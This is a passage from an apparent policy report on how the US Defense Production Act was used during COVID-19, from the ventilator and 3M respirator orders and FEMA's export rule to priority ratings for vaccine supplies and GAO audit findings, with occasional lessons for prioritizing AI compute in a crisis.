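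The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2020) pointed out the next day that the health rules already required manufacturers to pass their ratings on to parts suppliers. The memorandum therefore added little legal force once the department had signed a rated contract with a manufacturer. It could have mattered more to a manufacturer still waiting for its contract.

Wiggin and Dana also noticed that the list left out GM and took this as a sign that GM would not receive priority orders for ventilators, but the department announced GM's rated contract five days later. Even specialist lawyers could not tell from the memoranda which orders would follow.

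The department signed rated contracts with all six companies within 11 days of the memorandum. It announced the last five on April 13, together with two unrated contracts. The same week, it announced another rated contract with General Electric, for the ventilators that company would make with Ford. MPO (2020), a medical manufacturing magazine, reports a price of $336 million for 50,000 machines, due by July 13.

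Ford's ventilators cost about $6,700 each, well under half the price of GM's, mostly because Ford made a cheaper version of an existing machine from a company called Airon, whereas the Ventec machine that GM made combined five devices in one. Ford is also a rough comparison for GM because no memorandum directed the government to compel Ford. It made a larger number of simpler machines, and the Associated Press reported both orders complete at the start of September, according to Medical Xpress' *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020). Ford's contract also had a priority rating, so the comparison provides some evidence about the effect of the memorandum but none about the value of a rating.

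### What the government paid Philips

Philips had the largest of the rated ventilator contracts, at $646.7 million for 43,000 machines. The department gave it formal permission to proceed on March 30, three days before the memorandum that named the company, so the memorandum did not start that deal either. The Democratic-controlled House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy later obtained Philips's emails and contracts, and its staff concluded in *The Trump Administration’s Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020) that the government had overpaid by as much as $504 million.

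In 2014, Philips agreed to develop a ventilator for the stockpile. The government paid about $14 million toward the design and got an option to buy 10,000 machines at $3,280 each. Under the original schedule, Philips would have delivered them all by June 2019. After several extensions, the department did not exercise the option until September 2019, so the first 2,500 were due in June 2020 and the last in June 2021.

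On January 21, 2020, the day officials reported the first US coronavirus case, Philips offered to speed up deliveries. The department did not respond for six weeks. It then agreed to a contract change that Philips said would help, without first asking how much time the change would save. The new terms removed the interim deadlines and gave Philips until September 2022 to deliver all 10,000 ventilators.

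White House officials led by Navarro meanwhile negotiated a second contract, with Philips. The company's first proposal, on March 24, was $15,000 per ventilator plus $1.7 million for accessories. The contract signed on April 7 had the same total. The subcommittee's staff found no sign that anyone had tried to negotiate a lower price or used the Act as leverage. The department's contracting officers became involved only after the White House had agreed to the terms. They cut the advance payment from 50%, which Navarro had promised, to 10%, a reduction of about $259 million.

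The staff compared the features of the new model with those of the 2014 one and found them functionally identical. They then multiplied the price difference by the size of the order:

($15,000 − $3,280) × 43,000 = $503,960,000

This estimate is best read as an upper limit, as the words "up to" in the report's title suggest. It assumes that Philips would have supplied 43,000 more machines on an emergency schedule at the price it had agreed to in 2014 for 10,000. Philips said it had made the stockpile model only in small batches and could expand production of other models faster. The staff replied that the more expensive model was not yet on the market either, since Philips began rolling it out that March.

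The prices other customers paid give a more cautious estimate. From December 2019 to May 2020, 92 other US buyers ordered 5,339 of the same $15,000 model, and none paid more than the government. A Florida buyer paid $10,400 each for 155, a price that would have saved the government about $198 million. A Missouri buyer paid $9,327 for a single machine, a price that would have saved about $244 million. Even on these figures, the government paid far too much for an order of that size.

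In a statement quoted by the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020), Philips said it did "not recognize the conclusions" of the staff report. The health department opened an internal investigation and a legal review of the contract, according to ProPublica, whose reporting had prompted the subcommittee's inquiry.

The ban on higher prices for rated orders should have given officials a strong position in price negotiations. Philips could have argued that no unrated order was comparable to one for 43,000 machines on a rushed schedule, but officials never pressed the point. The power to have their order filled first did not help them get a fair price, because they did not ask what other buyers were paying or what the cheaper models could do.

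### How many ventilators arrived, and when

GAO counted nine priority-rated ventilator contracts by the end of September 2020. They covered 180,906 machines and were initially worth about $2.3 billion. Officials cited in the summary of GAO's report said that nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators had been delivered. That cannot be right if it refers to the original quantity, since elsewhere in the report an official says only that the "majority" had arrived and that the department had recently reduced two of the contracts because demand had fallen.

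Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers* (2020) reports that the department ended the Philips contract after 12,300 machines, limited Vyaire to 4,000, and cut a contract with Hamilton Medical. The Hamilton contract is not among the nine that GAO lists as rated.

| Maker | Ordered | Delivered, or limit after the cut | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric and Ford | 50,000 | 50,000 | About $6,700 |
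| Philips | 43,000 | 12,300 | $15,000 |
| General Motors and Ventec | 30,000 | 30,000 | About $16,300 |
| Vyaire | 22,000 | 4,000 at most | About $18,500 |

The Philips and Vyaire cuts removed at least 48,700 of the original 180,906 ventilators, more than a quarter, leaving about 132,000 at most. The officials may have meant that companies had delivered nearly all of this smaller number. The two carmakers' 80,000 machines made up 44% of the original total but at least 60% of what remained. Established manufacturers also expanded production. Philips increased its ventilator output fourfold in five months, according to RT Magazine.

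Few of the ventilators were ready for the first wave of the pandemic, which peaked in April. GM planned to ship about 600 that month. The seven contracts of April 13 were to provide 6,190 ventilators by May 8, out of an eventual 137,431, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS to increase Strategic National Stockpile's ventilator count*. The department expected all its ventilator contracts, rated and unrated, to provide about 41,000 by the end of May and 187,000 in total, so nearly four-fifths would arrive after May.

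Officials had placed these orders amid alarming forecasts. One doctor estimated in March that 960,000 Americans would need a ventilator, when the country had perhaps 170,000 of all kinds. New York's governor said his state alone needed 30,000. Doctors hoped that social distancing would spread the cases out so that several patients could use the same machine in turn. Officials could not know in March whether distancing would work, and ordering too many ventilators would do much less harm than ordering too few.

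By the end of August the department was canceling orders for ventilators that were "no longer required", a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Federal health officials said they had enough ventilators to meet the maximum national capacity in a crisis, TribLive reported. GAO did not count how many of the new machines were used in hospitals and how many were in storage, and the department did not give it detailed delivery data. Because most of the new machines were due after the spring peak and went to the stockpile, they served mainly as a reserve for later waves.

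## Respirators: the order to 3M and the limits on exports

When President Trump invoked the Act against 3M in April 2020, the company was already the world's leading maker of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out airborne particles. Unlike General Motors at Kokomo, 3M didn't have to find a factory or teach workers to make a new product. The dispute was over which countries would get the respirators it was already making. A government that wanted computing power from a cloud company with paying customers would face a similar problem.

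### 3M's output before the order

3M began raising production in January. On March 22 its chief executive, Mike Roman (2020), wrote in *3M CEO on COVID-19 response* that the company had doubled its worldwide output to more than 1.1 billion respirators a year. Its US plants were making 35 million a month, more than 90% of which were going to healthcare workers. Roman (2020) reported in *3M outlines latest COVID-19 response* that by March 31 the company had delivered 10 million respirators in seven days.

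These figures come from 3M, which had an interest in looking cooperative. But the doubling cannot have been a response to the order, because Roman announced it 11 days before Trump signed anything about 3M.

An order could still change where the respirators went. 3M made more than 60% of its respirators outside the United States and exported some of its American output to Canada and Latin America.

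### The request to stop exports

On the weekend before the order, the administration asked 3M to import more respirators from its foreign plants and to stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M refused to stop the exports but agreed to import more, and within days it had China's approval to ship 10 million respirators to the United States.

On April 2 Trump signed a presidential memorandum titled *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*. It directed FEMA, through the homeland security secretary, to use all its powers under the Act to acquire N95 respirators from "any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate" of 3M. FEMA's administrator would decide how many to acquire. The memorandum set no price and did not mention exports.

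In an August review of its use of the Act, the White House (2020) said the memorandum directed 3M to scale up production to maximum capacity. The memorandum contains no such instruction, and 3M said its plants had been at maximum production since January.

In a public statement the next day, 3M (2020) welcomed the priority orders but objected to ending the exports, warning that this would harm healthcare workers in countries where it was a critical supplier. It also expected other countries to retaliate by stopping their own exports, as some already had, which would leave the United States with fewer respirators than before. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, made a similar point, saying that Canada also sent the United States essential health supplies, along with thousands of nurses who crossed the border to work, according to the Southeast Missourian's *3M fires back at Trump over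 order to produce more face masks*.

On April 6, four days after the memorandum, the administration and 3M agreed that the company would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plant in China, and would keep supplying Canada and Latin America from its US plants. "So the 3M saga ends very happily," Trump said that day (Fortune, 2020). The administration secured imports that 3M had never opposed and gave up on stopping the exports.

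### Why the imports needed an agreement

Title I does not bind foreign suppliers, but the memorandum named 3M's subsidiaries and affiliates, perhaps to reach the foreign plants through their American parent. FEMA could place a priority order with 3M in Minnesota, and 3M could tell its Chinese subsidiary to fill it, but the Act could not make Chinese officials let the shipment leave. Refusal was a real possibility. According to the White House, China had bought up at least two billion masks earlier in the pandemic.

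The settlement therefore depended on diplomacy. The administration promised to work on removing export and regulatory barriers. FEMA also ran an "air bridge" that flew in medical supplies from foreign manufacturers, cutting shipping times from weeks to days. FEMA's *Applying the Defense Production Act* (2020) specifically notes that the agency did not use the Act for these flights.

FEMA placed a priority order with 3M for 10 million N95 respirators, and the first 600,000 or so arrived on April 12, ten days after the memorandum. They probably came from China, since the order was for the same number that China had just approved and FEMA called it a "new source" of respirators. By July 7 FEMA had started a fourth priority order for N95s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act (DPA)*. These orders put FEMA ahead of 3M's other customers once the respirators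 were available to ship, but they could not get the respirators out of China. An order to an American chip designer likewise could not get its chips out of a foreign factory.

### What was redirected and what was new

A FEMA official told GAO that 166.5 million respirators had arrived by September 10, 2020. In mid-August, the White House had reported a higher figure, 169 million imports from 3M, perhaps because its count included sales to other customers. Neither source includes the date of the last delivery, so 3M may have met the three-month schedule or missed it by several weeks.

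Most of these respirators were probably redirected from other countries. Roman put 3M's worldwide output at between 92 million and 100 million a month, so the plants outside the United States were making 57 million to 65 million. The agreement required them to send an average of 55.5 million a month to the United States, or 85% to 98% of what they made. If the deliveries took until mid-August, the share was still about 60% to 70%. Some of these respirators might have gone to American buyers anyway. 3M also expected to start using new capacity in June or July, so some of the imports were probably new output. But unless foreign production rose very fast, buyers in other countries must have received fewer respirators.

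It is harder to tell how many respirators 3M would have imported without the order. China approved the first 10 million, 6% of the total, in the week that Trump signed the memorandum, after 3M had agreed to import more. A commitment to a much larger number came only after he signed it.

The White House cites 3M, along with General Motors, as a case where the Act worked as a "forcing function". 3M says it was already cooperating. Both accounts could be partly true, because 3M cooperated on imports and resisted on exports. The threat to its exports gave 3M a reason to commit to importing a large number of respirators in return for continuing to supply its foreign customers. The case that the order had an effect is therefore somewhat stronger for 3M than for General Motors, which would have built its ventilators anyway. But the threat came from the administration's demands and Trump's public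 attacks as well as from the Act, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

The increase in American production came mainly from investment. The White House credited the memorandum with an extra 39 million respirators a month, but 3M attributed its expansion under Defense Department contracts to new machines, which it planned to start up in Wisconsin in June and later move to South Dakota. The White House's tables split the 39 million between two federally funded projects, one due to add 13 million a month from June and the other 26 million a month from October. In August the White House wrote that 3M was "now producing" the extra 39 million, although two-thirds of it was not due until October.

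| Source of 3M respirators for the US | Respirators per month | Planned or actual start | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US output | 35 million | By March 22 | 3M's own expansion from January |
| Imports | 55.5 million on average | April | The April 6 agreement, Chinese approval and priority orders |
| First increase in US output | 15 million | June | Investments 3M announced before the federal contracts |
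| First federally funded increase | 13 million | June | $76 million under Title III |
| Second federally funded increase | 26 million | October | Pandemic relief money |

The two increases planned for June may come partly from the same machines. Even if they do not, they total about half of the planned monthly imports. Redirecting existing output brought in more respirators, and sooner, than building new capacity, but only because 3M already had foreign plants that were sending their output elsewhere. FEMA and the health department later put priority ratings on orders for nearly 889 million respirators from all suppliers.

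### The rule on exports

On April 3, the day after the 3M memorandum, Trump signed another directing FEMA to keep five types of protective equipment in the country. FEMA did this through an allocation order, issued as a temporary regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, cited in Arnold & Porter's *For Domestic Use Only* (2020), the government had not used its allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

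FEMA's export rule, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), took effect on April 7, only four days after the memorandum. The president had delegated Title I authority over medical supplies to the Department of Homeland Security only on March 27, and the department passed it to FEMA on April 1. FEMA had no general rules for using that authority until May 13, five weeks after the export rule took effect. FEMA also skipped the usual public comment period, as the Act allows in "urgent and compelling circumstances".

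FEMA's speed may be hard to repeat with AI compute. FEMA could move faster partly because it did not yet have its own allocation rules, while the Commerce Department's rules require it to prepare a plan first. Matching that speed would require Commerce to produce its plan in a few days, or the president to give the job to another agency, as he did in March 2020.

The findings required by section 101(b) did not slow FEMA either, because it relied on the president's general finding of March 18 about "health and medical resources" for all five types of equipment, from respirators to gloves. A president could presumably make a similar finding about computing resources early in a crisis, before any agency had decided what to allocate.

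FEMA revised its list of export-restricted goods twice as shortages changed. In August it dropped industrial N95s and reusable respirators, according to JD Supra's *Update on FEMA's Export Restrictions*. In December it added syringes and needles because it expected vaccination to use up the supply, according to the Federal Register's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020).

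| Period | Goods that needed FEMA's approval for export |
|---|---|
| April 7 to August 10, 2020 | N95s and other filtering respirators, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, medical gloves |
| August 10 to December 31, 2020 | Surgical N95s, surgical masks, nitrile gloves, surgical gowns |
| December 31, 2020 to June 30, 2021 | The same, plus certain syringes and hypodermic needles |

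The rule lasted almost 15 months. By May 2021, some American suppliers had more than they could sell at home, and FEMA let them apply to export the surplus if they could show they had tried to find domestic buyers.

### How customs officers held shipments

Exporters already had to describe their cargo in an electronic filing. Customs officers checked these filings for goods on the list, held any listed shipment that was not exempt, and notified FEMA. A review group then decided what to do with the shipment. In the first weeks, customs officers focused on commercial quantities, which customs guidance defined as shipments worth more than $2,500 or with more than 10,000 items, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Government Restricts Exports*.

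FEMA could buy some or all of the goods through a priority order, send them back for sale in the United States, or allow the export. The rule listed six factors for FEMA to consider, including domestic need, signs of hoarding, disruption to supply chains, humanitarian concerns and relations with other countries. FEMA promised a decision within a "reasonable" time but set no deadline, so an exporter could not know how long its goods would be held at the port.

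According to Faegre Drinker's *Administration Halts Exports of Personal Protective Equipment* (2020), the April 3 memorandum and a White House statement meant to clarify it at first left exporters and customs officers unsure which exports were allowed.

Breaking the rule carried the Act's usual penalty. FEMA also cited a separate law against illegal exports, which allows up to ten years in prison and was therefore a much stronger deterrent than anything in the Act.

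The export limits worked because masks and gloves have to pass through a port or an airport, where an officer can stop them. Customs could hold a crate of accelerators in the same way. But a cloud company can sell computing time to a foreign customer without shipping anything. To keep that time for domestic users, the government would have to rely on the company's own records or put inspectors inside the company.

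### Exemptions and the risk of retaliation

The rule mainly targeted brokers and distributors who bought American supplies to resell abroad. From the start, it exempted manufacturers that had exported continuously to the same foreign customers since at least January 1, 2020, if they had sold at least 80% of their US output of that item at home over the previous year. Roll Call reported that this exemption seemed designed to protect 3M's exports after its deal with the administration.

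Ten more exemptions took effect on April 17. One covered all exporters' shipments to Canada and Mexico, less than three weeks after the administration had asked 3M to stop supplying Canada. Others covered charitable donations, transfers within a company to its foreign plants, diplomatic shipments, and foreign goods passing through the United States. For several of these, the exporter had to file a signed letter explaining why the shipment qualified. FEMA could withdraw any exemption at any time.

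FEMA justified the exemption for Canada and Mexico with much the same argument 3M and Trudeau had made. It argued that the three economies share supply chains for food, energy, cars and other essentials, so a shortage of masks among Canadian or Mexican workers could interrupt supplies to the United States. FEMA also argued that blocking humanitarian donations would give "strategic competitors" an opening.

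The 3M numbers show why the government backed down. If 3M met the 80% test, it was exporting at most a fifth of its US output, or at most about 7 million respirators a month at the April rate. The deal brought in 55.5 million a month, so stopping the exports would have been a net loss if it had reduced those imports by even 13%. China, the main source, had just agreed to release 10 million respirators. It might not have retaliated over masks meant for Canada, but a public American ban on exports would have made it easier for Chinese officials to refuse the next request.

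Nobody knows how much retaliation a full ban would have provoked, because the administration backed down first. But the threat of retaliation was credible enough to change American policy within days. A country that depends on imports of a product has little to gain from blocking its own exports of it, and may have much more to lose.

### What the rule kept in the country

FEMA's published rules give no total for the goods it bought at the border or sent back for domestic sale. The White House's list of actions under the Act includes an April 10 memo compelling the sale of respirators in shipment, but gives no quantity. The entry may refer to the two importers that the health department required to sell it their masks.

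The best-documented seizure involved hoarding rather than exports. The White House reports that, after the April 3 memorandum, the Justice Department found a hoard of 192,000 N95 respirators, 130,000 surgical masks and 299,000 pairs of gloves, which officials sent to hospitals and emergency workers. This appears to be the seizure that AdvaMed (2020), a trade group for medical device makers, dates to April 2, before the memorandum. Officials acted under the Act's ban on hoarding, which is separate from the allocation power, and paid the owner the goods' pre-pandemic value. The 192,000 respirators equaled about four hours of production at 3M's US plants.

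The rule may also have deterred companies from trying to export, and those lost exports would not appear in any count of shipments. But it did not end the shortages. In early September, five months after the rule took effect, FEMA still had unfilled requests from state, local, tribal and territorial governments for 15.8 million surgical masks and 149.3 million nitrile gloves. By December 9, unfilled requests had fallen to about 13 million for masks but risen to 168 million for gloves.

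Rising COVID-19 cases explain part of that demand. The rule could also do little about this kind of shortage, because the United States depended on foreign suppliers for much of its protective equipment, including gloves. An export ban can keep only the goods that would otherwise have left the country, which are a small part of the supply when most of it is imported.

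## Vaccine supplies, displaced customers and the auditors' findings

Priority-rated vaccine contracts are the best COVID-19 evidence of what might happen if the government claimed part of a full data center. Vaccine makers depended on suppliers and contractors that were already busy with other medicines, so a priority rating could take capacity from another customer. General Motors, by contrast, had an idle plant when the government ordered ventilators from it.

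### How a rating reached the suppliers

In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Defense Department and Health and Human Services, signed contracts for at least 100 million doses each with six vaccine developers: Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. All six eventually had DO ratings, but four of them got the rating weeks or months after the contract, according to the dates in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022).

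| Company | Contract for the first 100 million doses | Priority rating | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | August 11, 2020 | September 8, 2020 | 28 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5, 2020 | September 21, 2020 | 47 |
| Novavax | July 6, 2020 | September 10, 2020 | 66 |
| Pfizer | July 21, 2020 | December 22, 2020 | 154 |

Pfizer's rating came so late because the company refused to sign a rated contract in July. The government could have tried to compel it under Title I but instead bought the doses without a rating. Pfizer later had trouble getting supplies, perhaps because suppliers had to fill its competitors' rated orders first. By December 14 its chief executive was asking for help under the Act, and by December 22 the company had a new rated contract.

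A developer's rating passed down its supply chain in the usual way. Moderna, for example, hired Lonza to make the active ingredient of its vaccine and Catalent to fill the vials, a step called "fill and finish". Rated purchases across the six supply chains included filters, glass vials and the disposable plastic bags that line bioreactors, the tanks where manufacturers grow cells.

The system needed a lot of supervision. *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, a December 2020 Defense Department article on DVIDS, describes how Navy captain Brian Durant trained companies to pass on their ratings and often explained the rules to their suppliers himself. He was prepared to trace a rating as far as the maker of a custom screw. Companies could use the ratings only for US government orders, even if they were selling the same vaccine to other countries.

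The government also gave ratings directly to some suppliers, including Corning, which made vials, and Cytiva, which made bioreactors and bags. Both ratings came under the Commerce Department's system, which would normally apply to AI accelerators. Cytiva's contract included $32 million to expand production.

Production equipment needed separate permission. Pfizer's December rating covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and some assemblies. On February 5, 2021, more than six weeks later, the Biden administration announced it was extending the rating to filling pumps and filtration units. Accelerators appear to count as production equipment under the Commerce rules, so an agency wanting a cloud company to buy more would save time by authorizing those purchases in the original order.

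### What the ratings sped up

In February 2021, GAO reported that at least one manufacturer was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that before the pandemic had shipped within a week. GAO's April 2021 report, *COVID-19 Vaccines*, states that by March most of the six vaccine companies said supply problems were not holding up production. They generally credited the ratings with keeping supplies flowing. The average number of doses released each week tripled, from 8 million between December and mid-February to 24 million between late February and late March.

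The ratings were only one of several possible causes. Pfizer and Moderna were getting higher yields from their production processes, and companies were adding production lines. The Army Corps of Engineers helped manufacturers get permits and equipment. Operation Warp Speed also sent planes to Europe to collect specialized equipment that would have taken weeks to arrive by sea.

Pfizer had no rating for most of 2020, but it was the first company to get emergency authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on December 11. By the end of February its US plants had supplied 48 million doses, compared with 55 million for Moderna, which had held a rating since September. The comparison is rough, because Pfizer was a large company making the vaccine in its own plants, while Moderna had never manufactured a commercial product. Still, it shows that an established manufacturer could start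 production without a rating. Pfizer's request for one suggests that a rating became more useful as production grew and supplies ran short.

A rating also couldn't make a factory work properly. Emergent BioSolutions, a rated contractor, made both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at one plant. In March 2021 it had to stop production there for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. About 300 million doses were reportedly contaminated or expired and had to be destroyed. The government turned to Merck, an experienced vaccine maker, under another rated contract. Merck needed seven months to start filling vials, and the plant it was converting to manufacture the vaccine produced none in 2021.

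### When every order has the same rating

A rating gives a buyer no advantage over other buyers with the same rating. Suppose a company can make 1,000 filters a month, and six vaccine developers each place a DO-rated order for 250, all for delivery on the same day. The supplier accepts the first four orders it receives and must offer the last two developers a later date. Its unrated customers get nothing that month, and which vaccines go ahead depends on which developers ordered first.

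The actual shortages were so important that officials managed them directly instead of relying on that rule. They listed the critical supplies that all six vaccines needed, and military staff helped divide up what was available. In January 2021 the head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, described almost daily contact with "colonels and majors" about which customers should go first. The only allocation order that GAO found covered protective equipment, so officials must have rationed vaccine supplies without such an order.

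In theory, this let officials send supplies to the plants that could make the best use of them. But Bown doubts that they could do so efficiently, because the FDA decided independently which vaccines to authorize. Officials dividing up filters in the fall of 2020 could not know which companies would produce a usable vaccine. Officials dividing accelerators among several emergency projects would have a similar problem if they couldn't tell which project would succeed.

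A DX rating could have put one vaccine ahead of the others, but it requires cabinet-level approval and would have meant betting on one company. When rated companies competed for meltblown fabric, officials helped them find other suppliers and ways to make it. This was probably better because it increased the supply.

The ban on higher prices for rated orders may have prolonged the shortages, because it gave suppliers less reason to build new capacity for a huge but temporary surge in demand. Several large suppliers announced expansions anyway, so the rule did not remove the incentive entirely. Bown argues that the government should have paid more suppliers to expand, as it paid Cytiva.

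### The Tepezza shortage

Horizon Therapeutics is the best-documented displaced customer. It sells Tepezza, then the only FDA-approved drug for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can threaten sight. Horizon relied on Catalent to fill its vials, and in December 2020 Catalent canceled production slots it had guaranteed by contract. On December 17, Horizon Therapeutics (2020) announced that vaccine orders under the Act had taken the capacity. It stopped putting new patients on the drug that day and expected to run short by the end of the month.

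S&P Global identifies the vaccine as Moderna's. Section 707 protected Catalent from damages for complying with the order. Horizon's chief executive publicly thanked the administration for its work on vaccines.

CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center, reported in *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* that about 2,000 patients may have gone more than four months without the drug. One of them, Vicki Grant, had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Horizon also postponed two clinical trials.

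The interruption halted Tepezza sales. The drug brought in $344 million in the last quarter of 2020. In the first quarter of 2021 it brought in $2.1 million, all from an accounting adjustment for the previous year, according to Horizon Therapeutics (2021). Sales then rose to $453.3 million in the second quarter, Business Wire reports. Horizon lost about three months of Tepezza revenue but recovered quickly, helped by strong demand from new patients.

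Horizon ended the shortage largely by developing a process that yielded more vials per production slot. The FDA approved the process on March 30, 2021, in time for deliveries to resume in April. A displaced AI company might similarly get more work from its remaining accelerators, for example by running smaller models. But Horizon needed more than three months and a regulator's approval, and its patients had to wait.

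Nobody knows how many other customers lost their place in the production queue. Bown could not find a total for contracts that suppliers broke because of the Act. Horizon was a public company with one very profitable drug, so it had to tell investors about the disruption. A smaller or private customer might not have disclosed a similar one.

Johnson & Johnson's vaccine division, which itself benefited from a rating, told GAO that giving ratings to several vaccine makers could reduce supplies for other lifesaving medicines and encourage unnecessary stockpiling. Federal officials also reported that the ratings were starting to crowd out other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Health and Human Services replied that the shortages were mainly caused by worldwide demand, since manufacturers were trying to make vaccine for more than 7 billion people with existing factories. Demand probably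 was the main cause of the total shortage, but the ratings still affected which customers went without supplies.

### The Serum Institute's complaints

The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, bought bags and filters from US suppliers. In March 2021 its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, warned that US restrictions could limit production of the Novavax vaccine, according to The Wire Science's *SII Warns of Vaccine Supply Hit With U.S. Banning Raw Materials Export*. On April 16 he asked President Biden on Twitter to lift what he called an embargo.

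The United States had not banned exports of vaccine materials, and Bown calls the accusation that it had "factually incorrect". But a foreign buyer's order was unrated, so it could wait behind orders from six American vaccine programs. If orders from those programs took up everything a supplier could make, the foreign buyer would get nothing, just as under a ban.

Poonawalla said that from April his company could stockpile only half as much Novavax vaccine as it could have with US materials, according to The Tatva's *Amid vaccine shortage, SII CEO Adar Poonawalla request POTUS to lift raw*. This is his own estimate, and he had an incentive to blame Washington for delays. Fortune (2021) noted that he did not say whether the problem had affected the AstraZeneca vaccine, the institute's main COVID-19 product at the time. In 2021 the institute made about 40% more doses of that vaccine than US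 plants made of all COVID-19 vaccines combined. It kept producing on a large scale despite the shortage, but might have made even more with better supplies.

Worldwide shortages would have caused delays even without the Act. ABEC, which made bioreactor bags, had a lead time of 16 to 18 weeks in May 2021, and its customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for bags. After Poonawalla's appeal, the US government began working with India on supplies and shipped some materials to the institute in April and May. Until then, US officials had known much less about the needs of foreign plants than about those of the American programs. If the government put priority ratings on accelerators, foreign buyers could face the same treatment without a formal export control.

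### Removing the ratings

On June 3, 2021, the White House (2021) announced that it was removing the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi because it was confident in the supply of authorized vaccines. The contract changes are dated the next day. Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson kept their ratings. Bown thinks the foreign complaints contributed to the decision.

Removing the ratings may not have helped other buyers much. *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*, an article on the logistics news site FreightWaves, predicted a small effect. The three companies still needed the same scarce materials, and the remaining rated orders still came first.

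The FDA had not authorized any of the three vaccines by the end of 2021. Supporting them made sense in 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. The ratings were harder to justify after February 27, 2021, when the FDA authorized its third COVID-19 vaccine, although the failure at Emergent soon gave officials a reason to keep some alternatives. Officials removed the ratings more than three months after that authorization. An agency that issues priority orders for AI compute could avoid a similar delay by including a review date for the rating in each order.

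### What the auditors counted

In November 2020 GAO reported 43 contracts and agreements for March through September 2020, initially worth about $3.9 billion. They included both contracts with priority ratings and projects to expand domestic production. Well over half of the money was for ventilators, many of which the department later canceled. The $3.9 billion therefore does not measure what the government spent on rated orders.

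GAO's *COVID-19* (December 2021) reports 73 priority-rated contracts and orders through September 2021. GAO separately counted 60 projects to expand production, worth about $3.1 billion. Only six of those, worth about $200 million, used Title III of the Act.

| Rated contracts and orders | March–September 2020 | October 2020–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies, such as respirators and ventilators | 25 | 0 | 25 |
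| Vaccine supplies | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Tests | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 73 |

The number 43 appears in both reports with different meanings. In the later report, it is the number of ratings through September 2020, excluding the expansion projects counted in the earlier total. Neither total includes the April 2020 order on meat plants, since GAO was counting medical supplies.

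The 73 ratings included orders for more than 800 million N95 respirators. GAO's summary says the Act "prioritized delivery" of that number, but the body of the report gives it as the number ordered. Many probably arrived. The federal health preparedness agency, ASPR, later reported that the national stockpile had acquired about 747 million N95s since 2020, though that number may include respirators from unrated contracts.

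Other counts differ. The Defense Department reported 18 ratings for vaccines and treatments between August and December 2020. Fortune (2021) reported that a review by the news service KHN found at least 23 vaccine-related contracts under the Trump administration that invoked the Act. Some of the difference may come from whether a count includes suppliers. The ratings were also hard to find because the federal procurement database had no field for them and agencies did not have to report them.

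### Staffing and later reforms

The health department's contracting staff had little experience with the Act or training in using it. The department relied on the Defense Department to manage its production projects. In June 2020, three months into the emergency, the health department set up its own office for the Act. FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees. It borrowed 26 more people from elsewhere in the government, but only some of them knew the law and many needed training.

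In 2008 GAO recommended that several civilian departments consider approving programs and rating contracts in advance for supplies they would likely need in an emergency. The departments wrote rules for issuing ratings and later told GAO that procedures for rating contracts in advance were in place or under review. But in 2020 the health department still had to train staff and place its ratings during the emergency.

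FEMA completed a voluntary agreement with medical suppliers on August 17, 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency, and published a plan for protective equipment that December. Officials said they could do it faster next time. AI companies that wanted to pool computing power in a crisis would probably need an agreement ready beforehand.

GAO made two recommendations in November 2020 and has since closed both as implemented. The first was to improve the reporting of ratings. In July 2021 the White House budget office created a web page where agencies had to enter their COVID-19 ratings and update them at least quarterly. The second was for the health department to decide how it would use the Act to increase domestic production of medical supplies. The department had not done so by December 2021, but GAO accepted the steps it reported in March 2023.

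In June 2025 GAO said that agencies had acted on three of its four recommendations about the Act from 2020 and 2021. The remaining one was that the International Development Finance Corporation, a federal lender, evaluate whether its Title III loan program had worked. Progress on staffing was slower. By October 2021 FEMA had identified 10 employees who could help its office in an emergency, and the health and defense departments were two months late with a plan to reduce the health department's reliance on military contracting staff.

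The reporting reform made it easier to see which contracts had ratings. It did not require suppliers to report which other customers they had delayed, so agencies still cannot measure displacement.

### The dispute over the record

Some critics, including the members of Congress who pressed President Trump to invoke the Act faster in 2020, say the government used it too late and too narrowly. Others say it mostly relabeled what companies were already doing. Still others say it distorts markets by taking goods from other customers and discouraging suppliers from expanding.

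The relabeling argument works well for General Motors and much of 3M's increase in production, but not for Catalent, which would not have canceled Horizon's guaranteed slots without a priority order.

The same case is the strongest evidence of distortion, but priority orders are meant to displace other customers. They are justified if the new use is worth more than the old one. In December 2020, a vaccine was ready and COVID-19 was killing hundreds of thousands of people a month worldwide, so the new use was very likely worth more, despite the harm to Tepezza patients. The case for displacing other customers was much weaker for vaccines that still had no US authorization the following spring.

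Bown also describes a slower distortion. The government's contracts gave it all the early US-made doses, and companies did not know when they could export from their American plants. This probably encouraged them to build separate supply chains in Europe, where Pfizer and Moderna later added most of their new capacity. Europe overtook the United States in vaccine production in May 2021 and had made about 2.5 times as many doses by the end of the year.

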